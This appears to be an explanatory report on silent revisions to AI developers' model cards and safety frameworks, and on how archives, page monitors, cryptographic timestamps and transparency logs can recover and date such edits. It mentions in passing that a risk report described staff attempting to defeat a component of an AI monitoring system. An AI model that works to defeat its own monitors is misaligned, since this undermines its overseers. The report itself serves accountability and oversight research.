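None of these cards has a version number. Anthropic gives the fullest account of its edits, but some entries are much more detailed than others. When Anthropic corrected a test description in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, it printed the old phrase, "a 1M token limit", beside the new one, "an unlimited token budget". One entry for the Claude 4 card reads "Added footnote 28", with no mention of what the footnote is about.

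A day after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote in a revision entry that it had removed a quotation because the words came from a different model. It had also "corrected findings" from Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report. Readers could not tell from the entry what the original findings had been or whether the new ones were more favourable.

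Text added to a card after release can look older than it is, because the date on the cover does not change. On 5 December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 card clarifying that Anthropic had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. The cover still reads "November 2025", so someone who skips the changelog would think the card had included this assurance when the model was released.

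Keeping old files online can also mislead readers. In April 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), to accompany the Mythos Preview card. Three days later it corrected the report to make clear that its staff had tried to defeat only one key component of a monitoring system rather than the whole system. The June card for Fable 5 still linked to the uncorrected version after the edits of 25 June. Readers who follow that link will find the broader claim, with no sign in the file that Anthropic has withdrawn it.

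OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card a day after publishing it and added a sentence explaining that the update covered safeguards for customers who use the model through its API. The added sentence does not list the changed passages, so readers need a copy from the first day to find them.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the company may update cards "from time-to-time", for example to add new test results. The company's *Model cards* list gives each card a single date, labelled "Updated", even when that is the model's release date, as with Gemini 3 Pro ("Updated 18 November 2025"). Readers therefore cannot tell from the label whether a card has ever changed, and a later edit would replace the only exact date they have.

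Some of Google DeepMind's cards also rely on other cards for part of their content. The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for acceptable uses and more on the model's limitations. Editing the older card would change the information readers get about the newer model without changing the newer file.

The number of edits to a card is a poor guide to whether any of them are important. ConductAtlas (2026), an outside monitor, recorded 251 sentence-level changes to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026. Nearly all seem to have involved spacing, punctuation or page numbering, and in its summary the monitor reported no apparent change to the safety findings.

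### Gemini 3 Deep Think

A model card can become out of date without anyone editing it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) was a separate card for a mode that spends longer on hard problems. For the next generation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as "an optional setting" of the main model, so readers had to rely on that card for both the model and the mode.

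That card was still the public documentation for Deep Think when Google updated the mode on 12 February 2026 and its reasoning score jumped. Google's spokesperson first told Gallagher that the Gemini 3 Pro evaluations covered the update, then said that further safety tests had shown it was fit to release.

Gallagher suspected that the updated Deep Think mode was running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out a week later. Google's announcement of that model, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, is stronger evidence than the timing. It mentions the previous week's Deep Think update and calls the new model "the upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible". In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi also concluded that the new Deep Think was a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro.

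The spokesperson's first answer is hard to reconcile with that announcement. It may have been a loose way of describing a closely related model, since Google calls Gemini 3.1 Pro the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series. The second answer suggests that Google did test the new system before launch, and the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro may report those same tests. In that case Google ran the safety tests on time but published the results a week late. The card's only date is "February 2026", which covers both releases, so it doesn't show whether the tests are the same.

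For that week, the public card for Deep Think described the older model. Comparing copies of the card would not have exposed the problem, because the text had not changed. Gallagher had reason to ask only because Google advertised a large jump in the score.

### Cards on Hugging Face

A PDF does not record its earlier versions, so readers depend on the developer to write a changelog and keep the old files. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, a model's card is a text file called README in the same repository as the model's weights. The site uses Git, a system for tracking changes, and stores each saved edit with a date, an account name and a short message. Anyone can compare two versions of the card line by line and see whether the weights changed at the same time.

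Meta publishes its open Llama models and their cards on Hugging Face, which keeps a history of changes to the files in each repository. Readers can therefore see how a card has changed even if Meta writes no changelog. The history doesn't cover changes to pages that the card links to. If a company also offers the model through its own app, the history doesn't show changes to the app's system prompt or filters either.

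A model card's Git history often gives little explanation of its edits. If an editor accepts the hosting site's default message, the history shows only "Update README.md", whether the edit fixed a comma or removed a warning. The account name may belong to an employee who uploaded someone else's text. For edits made on an editor's own computer, Git takes the date from that computer's clock, which can be wrong.

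Git also lets the owner rewrite the history of edits, and Hugging Face provides a command that squashes all the edits into one. Owners can have ordinary reasons to do this, such as tidying up after hundreds of automatic uploads, but the old history cannot be recovered from the site afterwards. An owner can also delete the whole repository or make it private. A Hugging Face history is therefore good evidence that the listed edits were made, but weaker evidence that the list is complete.

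### What disclosure surveys measure

Researchers have paid far more attention to how much information cards disclose than to how cards change. Liang and colleagues, cited by Zhu, examined 32,111 model cards and found that developers filled them in very unevenly. The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information about their models and how people use them. Its 2025 edition found that transparency had declined after an earlier improvement.

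Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the index, gives Anthropic one point for disclosing how it acquires training data. The point is based on a passage in the Claude 4 card about web pages, data from other companies and data from users who had agreed to share it. Because the point is for disclosure, it would be the same whether Anthropic had left the passage unchanged since release or had rewritten it several times without notice. Correcting the false coding-test figures in the same card would not affect the point either.

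No one knows how often developers silently revise model and system cards. Zhu's study of safety frameworks excludes these cards because they report what a company had done at a particular time. That is sensible for a study of promises, but developers also rewrite cards, sometimes within a day. Measuring how often they do so silently would require a different definition of a material change, because cards consist mostly of findings rather than promises. A reasonable definition would include any edit that changes a test result, a conclusion about risk, a description of a safeguard or a statement about the training data.

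It would also require a complete set of old files. Most of the edits described here come from Anthropic's changelogs, so they cannot be used to estimate how often developers edit cards without listing the changes. The GPT-4.5 deletion is known because a writer who had read the original card noticed that OpenAI had removed a sentence.

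## What web archives and page monitors can recover

When a publisher keeps no public history of a page, the old text survives only if somebody else copied it before it changed. Web archives such as the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, store copies of pages from across the web. Page monitors check a short list of pages on a schedule and report what has changed. Neither can show what a page contained between visits.

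### How fast web evidence decays

Link rot is fairly easy to measure because a program can follow a link and record the error. Measuring content drift requires either an old copy of the page or a person who can tell what the link was for.

Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) measured link rot for the Pew Research Center in *When Online Content Disappears*. They checked whether just under a million pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl had collected between 2013 and 2023 still existed. They counted a page as gone only if the server returned one of nine error codes, so a page with entirely new text still counted as available.

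John Bowers, Clare Stanton and Jonathan Zittrain looked for both problems in links from *The New York Times* and summarised their results in *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks* (CJR, 2021). They used a script to test the roughly 1.6 million links from Times articles to specific pages on other sites. Reviewers then opened 4,500 of the links that still worked and judged whether each led to the information the article had referred to.

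*Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) started with about 1.06 million links in scientific articles, searched 19 web archives for captures from around the time each article came out, and compared the text of the usable captures with that of the live pages. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) revisited 4,795 pages that AI question-answering systems had cited, to see whether the pages still supported the systems' claims.

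| Study | Links or pages | Link rot | Content drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Pages from 2013–2023, checked in October 2023 | 25% | Not measured |
| CJR | Times links from 1996–2019 | 25% | 13% of working links |
| Jones and colleagues | Links in articles from 1997–2012, checked in August 2015 | 21% | 76% of comparable pages |
| Zhang | Cited pages from 2023, checked in October 2026 | 12% | 6% of readable pages |

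The drift figures vary so much mainly because the researchers defined drift differently. Jones and colleagues counted even small differences in wording. The Times reviewers ignored any change that left the relevant information in place, and Zhang used a language model to judge only whether the page still supported one claim. Jones and colleagues would have counted a safety policy's change from "will" to "may" as drift, but the Times reviewers might well have ignored it.

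Of the links in Times articles, 25% were dead and 13% of the rest had drifted, so roughly 35% no longer led to what the reporter had cited. Among the links that still worked, 4% of those from 2019 and 25% of those from 2009 had drifted.

Forecasters also publish on social media, where posts can disappear sooner. Chapekis and colleagues followed nearly five million tweets from spring 2023 and found that 18% were no longer public by mid-June. In 40% of those cases the user had deleted the individual tweet, and in the rest the whole account had closed or gone private. An archive that first visited each tweet a week after it was posted would have missed the roughly 10% that had already disappeared.

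### How an archive stores and finds a page

An archive's crawler starts with a list of addresses, fetches each page, and adds the links it finds to its queue. For each fetch, the archive stores the address, the time, and the server's response, including the file and some technical headers. If the file matches one already in the collection, the archive may record only the visit. These records are also useful because they show that the server was still sending the old text.

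When a reader opens a capture, the archive's software rebuilds the page in their browser, a process called replay. The software usually adds a banner and redirects the page's links and images to archived copies, so the reader sees something slightly different from the stored response. On the Internet Archive, the address of each capture includes its date and time as a 14-digit number. For example, 20090508003554 means 00:35:54 on 8 May 2009.

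The Memento protocol, published in 2013 as RFC 7089, lets software search for captures of a page by date. The software sends the page's ordinary address and the desired date to a service called a TimeGate, which directs it to a capture from around that date. Another service supplies a TimeMap, a list of all known captures of the page. Jones and colleagues used TimeMaps that combined the holdings of many archives.

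The capture nearest to a date may be from after it. Jones and colleagues give the example of a paper from 15 August 2009 that linked to the homepage of the IceCube Neutrino Observatory. The page changed almost completely between captures on 8 May and 27 August. The August capture is much closer to the paper's date, but it may show a version of the page that did not exist when the authors wrote. Anyone checking what a company had promised on a given day should therefore look at the captures on both sides of that day.

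Jones and colleagues did this for every link, and accepted a capture as reliable only if the texts captured before and after the article's publication matched on four measures of similarity. About 30% of the links passed. Another 14% had no captures, 15% had captures only before or only after the date, and 9% had captures that the researchers could not open or process. For about 32%, the captures before and after differed or fell short of the strict standard. Pages that seldom change are more likely to pass this test, so the drift among all the links may have been worse than 76%.

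It is safer to save a copy of a page when citing it. Perma.cc, a service from Harvard's law library, stores a copy for the writer to cite. The Times study was written by people who have worked on Perma.cc, and their CJR article ends with a list of archived copies of its links. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) describes Robust Links, which combines the live page and the archived copy in one link. A journalist who quoted a safety framework this way would give later readers the text and a date for it.

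### Dating an edit, and missing one

If one capture has the old wording and the next has the new, the publisher made the edit between those two dates. More frequent captures narrow this range.

Artificial Wasteland's *When the Wall Went Up* used this method to date changes to robots.txt, a file in which site owners tell crawlers which pages not to visit. In September 2026, the project found that 90 of the 859 sites it cited had rules against its crawler. For 55 of them, the Internet Archive had captures from before and after the ban appeared. The median gap between those captures was 4.1 days, but a tenth of the gaps were longer than 69 days and the longest was nearly four years. Another 19 sites already had the ban in their first capture from the study period, which gives only the latest date it could have been added.

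Uncertainty about an edit's date affects a forecast's score by the same arithmetic. In the earlier example, where the forecast went from 80% to 40% and the scores were 0.64 and 0.16, each day of doubt about the edit date widens the range of possible scores by 0.48/365, or about 0.0013. A four-day bracket leaves the score uncertain by about 0.005, which hardly matters, but the uncertainty grows to 0.09 with a 69-day bracket.

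Two identical captures do not prove that the page stayed the same in between, because the publisher may have changed it and then changed it back. Suppose a monitor checks every *k* days, and a change stays up for *d* days before the publisher reverses it. If the change is equally likely to begin at any point between checks, the wait until the next check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *k* days. The monitor sees the change only if that wait is no longer than *d*, which has a probability of *d/k*. When *d* is less than *k*, it therefore misses the change with probability

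1 − *d/k*

| Change stays up for | Daily checks | Weekly checks | Checks every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 50% missed | 93% missed | 98% missed |
| 2 days | None missed | 71% missed | 93% missed |
| 7 days | None missed | None missed | 77% missed |

In the Pew study, 6% of the tweets disappeared and later came back, for instance because the author had temporarily made the account private.

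Archives rarely capture pages at even intervals, so the average interval overstates their coverage. Suppose an archive captures a page on ten consecutive days and then not again for 81 days. The ten gaps between captures average nine days, and the formula with *k* = 9 gives a 78% chance of missing a two-day change. But the archive misses such a change only if it begins in the first 79 days of the long gap. Those are 79 of the 90 days in total, so the true chance is 88%.

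A second monitor helps only if it checks at different times from the first. If two weekly monitors check half a week apart, the chance of missing a change that lasts two days falls from 71% to 43%.

A capture shows what the server sent to one crawler at one moment. People in other countries or logged in to an account may have received a different version. The capture's date comes from the archive's own clock, so a reader who doubts the archive needs independent proof of the date.

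### What archives miss

In eight of the nine cases in which a company replaced an AI safety framework file under the same label, Zhu obtained the earlier file from the Internet Archive. One was Meta's original version 1.1, which the archive captured in the weeks before Meta replaced it. Without that capture, proving that Meta had changed the file would have required somebody's private copy.

That success depended partly on luck, because crawls miss many pages. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) examined 15 crawls of German university websites between 2013 and 2021, each of which stopped after about 100 million records. Around 27% of the addresses turned over each year. The crawls overlapped less than turnover alone would explain, and the researchers used the difference to estimate that an average crawl had captured only 46% of the pages it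 could have reached.

Archives therefore have to choose which pages to visit first. *Pre-Crawl Prioritization and Seed Classification for Large-Scale Web Archiving* (2026), a project that the Internet Archive supported, recommends prioritizing pages that are valuable, likely to change or at risk of disappearing. Safety frameworks are valuable, but a crawler that ranked pages by how often they change might give them low priority, because many companies revise theirs only once or twice a year. People can ask the Internet Archive to capture a particular page immediately.

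Even a successful visit may not capture a page's text. Many sites first send a nearly empty page, and a script fills it in once it reaches the reader's browser. In October 2026 Zhang fetched 7,293 pages with a simple program that does not run scripts. Servers returned the success code, 200, for 60% of the requests, but about 21% of those responses lacked the page's main content. Some were nearly empty pages, and others were error pages or tests to block bots. A language model classified the responses, and a reviewed sample suggested that the true share without main content was somewhat lower than 21%.

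One text copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of companies' frameworks, has the labels "Published" and "Last updated" but no dates after them. A script probably adds the dates when somebody opens the page.

An automated full browser can run a page's scripts, but the median page took 19.7 seconds to load that way, compared with 1.6 seconds for a simple request. The automated browser also missed some of the main content on three of the 47 pages that a person checked in an ordinary browser. Interactive forecasts are especially hard to archive because the dates on the screen may depend on settings and calculations that no single file contains.

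Crawlers also can't get past most logins and access forms. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework through a portal, and Zhu could not retrieve any of the three versions Anthropic later withdrew. If Anthropic had posted them as ordinary files, as it does its scaling policy, the Internet Archive would have had a better chance of saving them.

Site owners can ask the Internet Archive to exclude their sites, which also hides existing captures. Exclusion can protect privacy and copyright, but a company could also use it to hide evidence of its own edits. The archive normally displays a notice that it has excluded the address, so a reader would know to look elsewhere.

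### Whether the copy is genuine

An archived page is often a composite of parts captured at different times. The crawler may have fetched a forecast's text in March and its probability chart in June, and the archive then shows both under the March date. *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2015) found that at most 17.9% of the archived pages in its sample were both complete and made up of parts that had existed at the same time.

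Replay can also let in material from outside the archive, as Lerner, Kohno and Roesner showed in *Rewriting History* (2017), a study of the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Some archived pages still loaded scripts or images from the live web, so whoever controlled the outside address could change what a reader saw. Other pages relied on a file that the archive had never captured. An attacker could put a new file at the missing file's address and have it archived, and the old page would then load it. Neither method required breaking into the archive or changing the stored text.

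Comparing hashes does not work well for detecting such tampering in replayed pages, because a page's hash can change even when nobody has altered the capture. For *Hashes Are Not Suitable to Verify Fixity of the Public Archived Web* (2023), Aturban and colleagues downloaded 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives 39 times each over 442 days. Each time, they computed a hash that covered the page along with its images and other parts. More than 88% of the pages produced at least two different hashes. The causes included files that loaded on one occasion and failed on another, and changes in how the archives displayed pages.

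These problems are less serious for safety frameworks and system cards, which are usually PDFs. A PDF normally holds its text and charts in a single file, so the archive captures them together, and the file's hash should stay the same as long as the archive returns the stored file. For ordinary web pages, a careful investigator would examine the stored response as well as the replay, note the capture time of every important image, and look for a second archive with the same text.

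American courts generally accept archive captures if someone vouches for them. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), the federal appeals court in New York approved the use of Wayback Machine screenshots after an Internet Archive employee explained how the system worked and compared the screenshots with the archive's own copies. The archive also supplies a standard affidavit for lawsuits. It warns that a capture's date applies to the page's main file, and that the images may be from another time.

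Courts are less willing to treat captures as beyond dispute. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that a trial judge was wrong to rely on an archived page for the terms of an online auction without requiring testimony. The court reasoned that the accuracy of a private archive can reasonably be questioned. Anyone using a capture of an old safety framework in court would therefore probably need an affidavit or a witness to help establish what the archive had stored. The parties could still argue about what the company's words meant.

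### News sites that block the Internet Archive

In January 2026 Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported that *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and USA Today Co. had begun blocking the Internet Archive. The publishers worried that AI companies might collect training data from the Archive's copies of their articles. By May, more than 340 American local news outlets were restricting its access (Deck and Tameez, 2026, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*). They included papers from large chains such as McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing. heise online's *Fighting AI training* reported that some European media were doing the same.

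Southern (2026) reports in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* that Reuters and *Time* block AI bots by default and admit only those they have approved. This rule could shut out a small archive or a new page monitor if the site mistook it for an AI company's crawler.

Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won't Stop AI* (2026) compares the blocks to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. The comparison is fair about the loss to historians, but a library's paper copies were never a convenient source of training data for the newspaper's competitors. Publishers have a real commercial interest in blocking the archive, though many might accept one that let the public read old articles but prevented bulk downloading.

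These counts cover news sites and provide little evidence about AI companies' own pages. But a news article is often the only record of what a company's spokesperson said about a policy, and reporters revealed several of the edits to policy pages. Publishers also edit their articles. If a news site corrects a quotation without a notice and no archive has the original, later readers will have trouble establishing what the company was first reported to have said.

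### Monitors that watch for changes

A page monitor fetches the same addresses on a schedule, compares each new copy with the previous one, and reports the differences. It covers far fewer pages than an archive but can check them much more often.

The Midas Project runs a tracker called AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Zhu considers it the closest earlier effort to the study of safety frameworks, but notes that it does not measure how common silent changes are. Zhu used such trackers to find versions that might exist, then confirmed each from the company's own pages or the Internet Archive's captures.

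Open Terms Archive, which began in the office of the French ambassador for digital affairs, tracks the terms and policies of online services. For each document, a contributor specifies the address, the part of the page that contains the terms, and any parts to leave out. The software saves the original page and a clean copy of the selected text, and keeps both in a public Git history. Readers can compare versions without menus and advertisements, and check the original page if they doubt the extraction.

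Without that kind of selection, monitors can produce many trivial alerts. On 2 September 2026, ConductAtlas reported a revision to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework page. Its captures from 27 August and 2 September had different hashes, but the only differences were in the "Keep reading" list of featured articles, where OpenAI had added a post about its Astra models and removed one about ChatGPT for teenagers.

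ConductAtlas correctly rated the change as low in severity. But its summary described a revision to the framework page "elevating recent safety-related content", and someone who read only that might have thought the change was significant. The summary also mentioned two removed articles, while the comparison below it shows only one. Anyone who uses an alert as evidence should read both versions of the text rather than rely on the summary.

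Other information can narrow the period in which a change could have happened. In this alert, the captures were almost six days apart, but the new article was dated 1 September, so OpenAI probably changed the list within about a day of the second capture.

The monitored page had only nine sentences, too few to contain the whole framework. If OpenAI kept the full text in a separate file and replaced that file at the same address, a monitor that read only the page would miss the change. To catch it, the monitor would also have to download the file and compare its hash or text with those of the earlier version.

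Failed fetches also cause false alerts. In Zhang's study of cited pages, 21.9% of sources appeared to have drifted when every response with status 200 counted as the real page. The figure fell to 5.8% after Zhang excluded responses without usable content. Of the 274 apparent changes, 217 came from bad responses, such as error pages and bot checks.

Suppose a monitor checks 50 policy pages every day, and 1% of its checks return an error page with status 200. It will send about 180 false alerts a year. If each policy changes twice a year, it will send only 100 genuine ones. Rechecking the page before sending an alert would remove most of the false ones if the failures were brief and unrelated, but it would not help with a site that had started blocking the monitor.

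Zhang's best combination of simple checks flagged a response if it had fewer than 930 characters of text, if the site had redirected the request to its homepage, or if the response resembled what the site returned for a nonsense address. In a reviewed sample, these checks caught 86% of the unusable responses and wrongly flagged about 6% of the good ones. The monitor could then open the flagged pages in a full browser. A monitor watching only a few dozen pages could use a full browser every time and keep the simple copy as a backup.

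Filtering out unimportant edits to the policy itself is harder. Few people would read a list as long as the one ConductAtlas produced for the Claude Sonnet 5 card. A monitor could hide small edits automatically, but that would also hide important ones, such as Meta's deletion of two words that narrowed the scope of its entire framework.

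## What hashes, timestamps and public logs can prove

Anyone who dates an edit from web captures has to trust the archive's clock. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to time-stamp a digital document*, looked for a way to date a file without trusting whoever held it. An examiner can test the ink and paper of an old contract, but a digital file can change without leaving a trace on the disk, so they set out to timestamp the data itself. They wanted the date to hold up even if the timestamping service conspired with its customer, and they did not want the service to see the document or keep records of it.

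Nobody can compute a file's hash before the file exists, so if other people saw the hash on 1 March, the file existed by then. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, add the reverse principle, that a file which reports an unpredictable event must date from after that event. For instance, a safety report that included the hash of a model's weights must have been finished after the weights were.

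### Linked timestamps

One of the 1991 solutions is a chain. The service numbers each document hash it receives, adds the time, and combines these with the link from the entry before. In simplified form, with H for the hash function, the link for entry 500 is

L₅₀₀ = H(500, time, document hash, L₄₉₉)

Suppose the chief scientist at Alder, the invented company, submits the 70% forecast on 1 March and it becomes entry 500. In December she wants to change it to 40%, and the service is willing to help. Changing entry 500 would also change L₅₀₀ and every later link, but later customers already have certificates with the old links. The service would have to recall all of those certificates, and one customer who kept an old one could expose the fraud. Inserting a new entry between 500 and 501 would fail for the same reason.

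A sceptic checks an entry by following the chain to a link that she already trusts. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing a trusted value in a newspaper advertisement every day, because libraries in many places would keep the paper on microfilm. If only one in every N entries has a trusted value, the check can take N steps. The chain also fixes the order of entries, which would help a scorer who needs to know which of a forecaster's probabilities came first.

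The other 1991 solution uses witnesses instead of a chain. The document's hash determines which of the service's customers must date and sign it, so a forger cannot choose friends to do it.

### A timestamp authority

Most of this machinery is unnecessary if everyone trusts the service. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out a standard for this simpler arrangement, usually known as RFC 3161. It works as follows:

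1. The forecaster's computer computes the hash of her file.
2. It sends the hash to a timestamp authority, often with a nonce, a large random number that it uses only once.
3. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result, and returns it as a token.
4. The forecaster's computer checks the signature, the authority's certificate and the hash. It also compares the time with a clock it trusts, or checks that the nonce matches, which rules out an old reply.
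5. Years later, anyone with the file and the token can recompute the hash and check the signature.

The authority never sees the forecast. But if it signs a false date, or someone steals its signing key and does so, the token won't reveal the fraud. The standard also lets an organisation run an authority for internal use. If Alder stamped its forecasts that way, outsiders would again have to take Alder's word for the date. A forecaster can reduce the risk by getting tokens from two unrelated authorities.

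Signature schemes and hash functions can become breakable over the life of a long-range forecast. Bayer and colleagues recommend stamping the file again with a stronger method before that happens. The new stamp must cover both the file and the old certificate. Renewing the certificate alone, as the 1991 paper suggested, fails if somebody learns to make two files with the same hash, because the old certificate would then also fit the forgery. A forecast about 2050 may need several renewals before anyone can score it.

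### A tree of eight documents

A hash tree lets a service date many documents by publishing a single value. Suppose eight documents have the hashes h1 to h8. The service hashes these in pairs, so that h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), and likewise for h56 and h78. It then hashes h12 with h34 to get h1234, and h56 with h78 to get h5678. Hashing those two together gives the root, which the service publishes.

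The owner of document 6 needs to keep only her file and three further hashes: h5, h78 and h1234.

| Step | What she has | What she adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Document 6 | Nothing | h6 |
| 2 | h6 | h5 | h56 |
| 3 | h56 | h78 | h5678 |
| 4 | h5678 | h1234 | The root |

If step 4 gives the published root, document 6 was in the tree. A different document would give a different h6, and reaching the same root from it would require two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly find while the hash function is sound. She also has to record whether each added hash goes on the left or the right, because changing the order changes the result.

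Each doubling of the number of documents adds one hash to the proof, so a proof has three hashes for eight documents and twenty for about a million. The owners of the other documents don't have to reveal them or even keep them.

OpenTimestamps uses such trees to put timestamps in Bitcoin's public record of payments, which is itself a linked chain. Computers around the world add a block of payments about every ten minutes, and each block contains the hash of the one before. Rewriting an old block would mean redoing the large amount of computation behind it and every later block.

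When someone submits a file on OpenTimestamps' page, *A timestamping proof standard*, the browser computes the hash, so the file stays on the user's computer. A public "calendar" server combines hashes from many people into a tree and puts the root in a Bitcoin transaction. The user's proof is the path from her hash to the block containing that transaction. According to Bitcoin Institute's *Peter Todd announces OpenTimestamps* (2016), the calendar servers make the service free and almost instant. Todd, who started the project, points out that one transaction can carry an unlimited number of timestamps. Until the transaction is in a block, the user has to trust the calendar server. Block times can also be wrong by an hour or two, which hardly matters for a forecast about next year but would matter for one made minutes before an announcement.

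The same method can protect archives. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd timestamped 750 million of the Archive's files, including books, videos and images. Nobody, even at the Archive, could now alter one without leaving evidence, but the timestamp cannot show whether a file was accurate when the Archive first stored it.

### Logs that expose removal

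A timestamp proves that one file existed, but it cannot show whether other files have been removed. An append-only log is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot remove or alter any unnoticed. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a set of logs for the certificates that browsers use to check which key belongs to which website. The companies that issue certificates submit them to the logs, where site owners can look for certificates they never requested.

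The operator of such a log keeps its entries in a hash tree and regularly signs the current size and root. Suppose a log had four entries in March and eight in June, and a reader saved the March root, h1234. To show that the first four entries are unchanged, the operator gives her h5678. She hashes the two values together and checks that the result matches the signed June root. If the operator had deleted or changed entry 2, the first half of the June tree would have a different hash, and the operator could not find a value that combined with h1234 to give the new root. She would detect the change even if she had saved none of the entries.

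A dishonest operator could instead keep two versions of the log, showing Alder's forecast as 70% to one reader and 40% to another, and extend each version consistently from then on. Neither reader would notice anything wrong alone. But if they compared signed roots for logs of the same size, they would find two different roots, both signed by the operator, which they could show to anyone as proof of misconduct. Somebody has to make the comparison, so these logs need independent auditors who exchange the signed roots they have seen.

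The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has extended this design beyond certificates in a project called SCITT. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes public logs of signed statements. The IETF published it as a standards-track RFC in June 2026, together with a standard for the receipts that the logs issue. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which specifies how programs should communicate with a log, was still a draft in May 2026.

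Under SCITT, an author signs a statement and sends it to a log. The log operator checks the signature and its own entry rules, adds the statement, and returns a signed receipt that anyone can check offline. If a file is too large or too sensitive to submit, the author can submit its hash instead.

Birkholz and colleagues wrote the standard mainly for software suppliers, and want to make it impossible for them to "hide or shred the evidence when it becomes inconvenient later". They also mention policy definitions as something an author might register, so the standard would cover a safety framework with little change. Each entry names its author and subject, and a reader can request everything an author has registered on a given subject. If Meta had registered both of its files labelled version 1.1, the log would have two entries under that label. If it had registered only the first, the replacement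 would have no receipt.

The standard describes several limits of a log. An author can register a false statement, register only some statements, or refuse to take part. Entries may not be in the order in which their authors signed them. If a thief steals the key that signs the receipts, the operator may roll the log back to a point before the theft and start again, but would then have to explain publicly why entries had vanished.

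### Sealing a forecast

A forecaster can publish the text of her prediction with a timestamp. If she wants to keep the text private at first, for example because it would move a market or reveal something confidential, she can seal the prediction by publishing only its hash, then reveal the text after the outcome. Readers hash the revealed text and check that the result matches the published hash. Sealing makes little sense for a safety commitment, because people can't rely on a commitment they can't read.

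Outsiders can easily work out a short forecast from its hash before the forecast is revealed. Suppose everyone knows that Alder's scientist always writes "I give a probability of __% that AI will handle most of our customer calls by the end of next year." There are only 101 whole-number percentages, so a competitor can hash all 101 sentences in a fraction of a second and see which one matches the published hash.

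She prevents this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it and keeping that value secret until the reveal. With 128 random bits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible random values for each percentage. A machine that tried a trillion a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. She has to store the random value as carefully as the forecast, because nobody can verify the text without it.

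The seal and a trusted timestamp together would stop the forecaster in the earlier exam example from passing off a 5% forecast written on 20 December as one from 1 January, because the earliest stamp she could get would be from 20 December. But the stamp would not show that anyone else had seen the forecast before the outcome. She might have kept it private, planning never to mention it if it turned out wrong.

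The difference between existing and being published matters even more for companies. A timestamp on a company's framework shows that the file existed by a certain date, but an unpublished draft could have one too. To show that the file was on the company's website, the forum also needs an archive capture or a public log entry.

A timestamp does not identify a file's author, because anyone can timestamp anyone's file. A digital signature inside the timestamped file shows that someone with a particular key endorsed the text, but not that they came up with it. If the key belongs to an institute, readers still won't know which analyst made the forecast.

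### Revealing only the correct forecast

A dishonest forecaster can exploit these tools without forging anything. Suppose she wants to look brilliant on three yes-or-no questions about AI, which have eight possible patterns of answers. She writes one forecast for each pattern, giving 95% probability to every answer in it. She then adds a different random value to each forecast, hashes all eight and gets a valid timestamp for each hash.

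The answers turn out to be yes, no and yes. She reveals the forecast for that pattern and not the other seven. The revealed forecast matches its hash, its timestamp is genuine, and its Brier score is 0.0025 on every question (lower is better). On each question, four of the eight forecasts were right and four were wrong, so the average score across all eight is (0.0025 + 0.9025) / 2, or 0.4525, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

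She could also avoid publishing eight separate hashes by putting the forecasts in a tree like the one above, publishing only the root, and later revealing one forecast with three further hashes. If a reader asked to see the other seven entries, she could say they belonged to strangers, because an OpenTimestamps proof also contains hashes from other people's files. Twenty questions would need 1,048,576 forecasts, which a program could write and stamp in one batch.

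A public, complete and signed list exposes a forecaster who opens only the sealed forecasts that turned out well. Before any outcome is known, she names one place where all her forecasts will appear and signs every entry. Each entry shows its number, the questions it covers and the date on which she will open it. Only the probabilities are sealed. If the questions were hidden too, she could later claim that the unopened entries were about something else. An append-only log stops her from removing entries.

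The scorer also needs a rule for entries that the forecaster never opens. If each counts as a complete miss, with a score of 1, opening only one of eight gives her an average of (0.0025 + 7 × 1) / 8, or about 0.875. Opening all eight gives 0.4525. She would do better to seal one honest forecast. The rule is harsh on a forecaster who has lost the random value needed to open an entry, but the scorer cannot tell that person from a cheat.

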